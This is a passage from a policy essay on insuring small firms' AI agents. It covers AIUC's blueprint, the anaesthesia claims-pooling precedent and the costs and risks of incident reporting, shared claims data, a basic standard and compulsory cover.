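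AIUC's blueprint, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, makes the same case in much more detail. Trout is its lead author and Dattani and Kvist are co-authors, so it isn't an independent second opinion. GovAI lists the blueprint on its website, but only one of the more than 30 authors works at GovAI. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings may be overstated because the company would profit from more specialist AI cover. Trout has disclosed his position at AIUC. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he states that he completed the article's research before he joined AIUC and without its money.

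The blueprint's best example is anaesthesia. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began to pool confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. The society recommended better practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. About one patient in 10,000 died in the 1970s, compared with about one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also became common in those years, so the drop wasn't due only to pooling claims.

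The discount probably mattered more to an anaesthetist than it would to the practice. A 20% discount saves $4,000 on a $20,000 premium but only $85 on one of AmTrust's $425 policies. Anaesthetists also performed similar procedures every day, and their professional society could tell them what to change. Small firms use agents for many different jobs, and most have nobody to receive such advice.

The two sides agree more about cyber insurance than their titles suggest. The blueprint, too, describes insurers that kept their data to themselves, failed to agree on minimum controls and relaxed their standards when competition was strong. It proposes that reinsurers and industry bodies press every insurer to adopt the same minimum controls, so that none loses customers by requiring them. This is the best available answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, whose argument depends heavily on competition.

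The blueprint adds that earlier agreement on controls such as MFA might have reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making MFA standard. That doesn't fit the smallest British firms, most of which adopted it without a specific cyber policy.

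It is less clear why insurers would cooperate sooner this time. Large American cyber insurers didn't form their data-sharing body, CyberAcuView, until 2021, more than 20 years after the first policies. The blueprint argues that insurers have less reason to keep data on agents to themselves because the data lose their value within months. It also argues that the data are less sensitive, since an agent's error rate doesn't help attackers or identify customers. But many underwriters may not see a problem to solve. In one survey the blueprint cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, though, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

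### What governments could add

Both sides want governments to make companies report serious AI incidents. Governments could also promote shared claims data, recognise a basic standard or make insurance compulsory. Each measure would cost small firms something.

| Measure | Main cost to a small firm | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A few hours per incident, and possible lawsuits | Firms avoid investigating their own errors |
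| Shared claims data | A longer claim form | Firms don't bother with small claims |
| A basic standard | About $3,000 to $5,000 a year for the six safeguards | Firms tick boxes |
| Compulsory cover | The premium, and any safeguards the insurer requires | Firms hide their agents or go uninsured |

#### Incident reporting

Existing reporting laws would not cover the practice. California's S.B. 53, signed in 2025, applies to large AI companies, and the American law on reporting cyber incidents applies to critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from high-risk uses of AI, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

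A wider reporting duty need not take much time on average. If 1% of 1,000 firms had a reportable loss each year and each report took four hours, the total would be 40 hours a year. But the work would fall on ten firms in the middle of a crisis, and their lawyers might advise them to write down as little as possible. People who reviewed AIUC's blueprint also worried that reports detailed enough to be useful could overburden firms that merely use agents.

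Governments could put the duty on vendors instead, since vendors often hold the logs and can see the same fault at many customers. But vendors may not know what an error cost, or notice a wrong payment that looked normal. The blueprint also recommends a voluntary, anonymous register, like the one NASA runs for American aviation. A practice could use it to report that its agent had nearly paid a fraudster, without having to tell its clients.

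#### Shared claims data

Pooling would help insurers learn much faster. In the earlier example, an insurer with 5,000 small customers needed almost six years to measure the effect of one control. Six such insurers could collect the same amount of data in one year if they asked the same questions and included firms that made no claim. American antitrust law already allows insurers to pool claims data, according to the blueprint, but they lack a reason to do it. A regulator could give them one by requiring them to contribute. Of the four measures, this would probably burden small firms the least, since they would only have to answer a few more questions after a loss.

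#### A recognised basic standard

A government could publish a short list of agent safeguards, much as Britain did for ordinary security with Cyber Essentials. The six safeguards in the table would cost the practice about $5,000 a year, or $3,000 if it phoned to confirm new or changed bank details instead of approving every payment. A firm whose agent only sorts its email should have to do less.

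With a list, insurers wouldn't have to invent their own questions, and vendors would have a target for their default settings. It wouldn't spread quickly by itself. Eleven years after Cyber Essentials launched, only 12% of small British businesses reported having the certificate. Government contracts were the most common reason for getting one, and they could support an agent standard too. Insurers treated the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical products as a test of insurability, and governments later wrote it into law. The mark also spared buyers from inspecting the wiring themselves, which is a reason to apply an agent standard to vendors first.

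#### Compulsory cover

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability (responsibility for harm even without carelessness) for some of the damage AI causes. Compulsory cover would protect clients of firms that could not pay for a large loss. It would also bring in careful firms that adverse selection might otherwise drive away.

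The price could be too high for many small firms. In the earlier example, insuring the agent's payment errors cost $3,077 a year even with a partner's approval, and the approval cost another $3,000, for a total of $6,077. If the agent saves the practice only $5,000 in staff time, the practice would do better to give it up. It might instead keep the agent without telling anyone, which would be easy because an agent can run inside ordinary office software.

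Hiding an agent could leave a firm without cover for the agent's errors, because some policies now cover AI only if the firm has disclosed it, according to *Nobody Will Underwrite Your Agent* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. A practice that concealed its agent to avoid a $3,077 premium might then have to bear a $100,000 loss alone. It would also be reluctant to ask for help after an error, and insurers would learn nothing from it. Voluntary cover could also lead firms to hide their agents if insurers charge much more to those that admit to having one.

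Professional bodies could reduce the temptation by requiring cover only from members whose agents handle clients' money. They could check compliance when members renew their licences. Another option is to require vendors to insure the agents they sell. Vendors could recover the cost through subscriptions, so a small firm couldn't avoid paying by hiding its use of agents. Careful customers would subsidise careless ones unless vendors charged less for agents with a payment cap.
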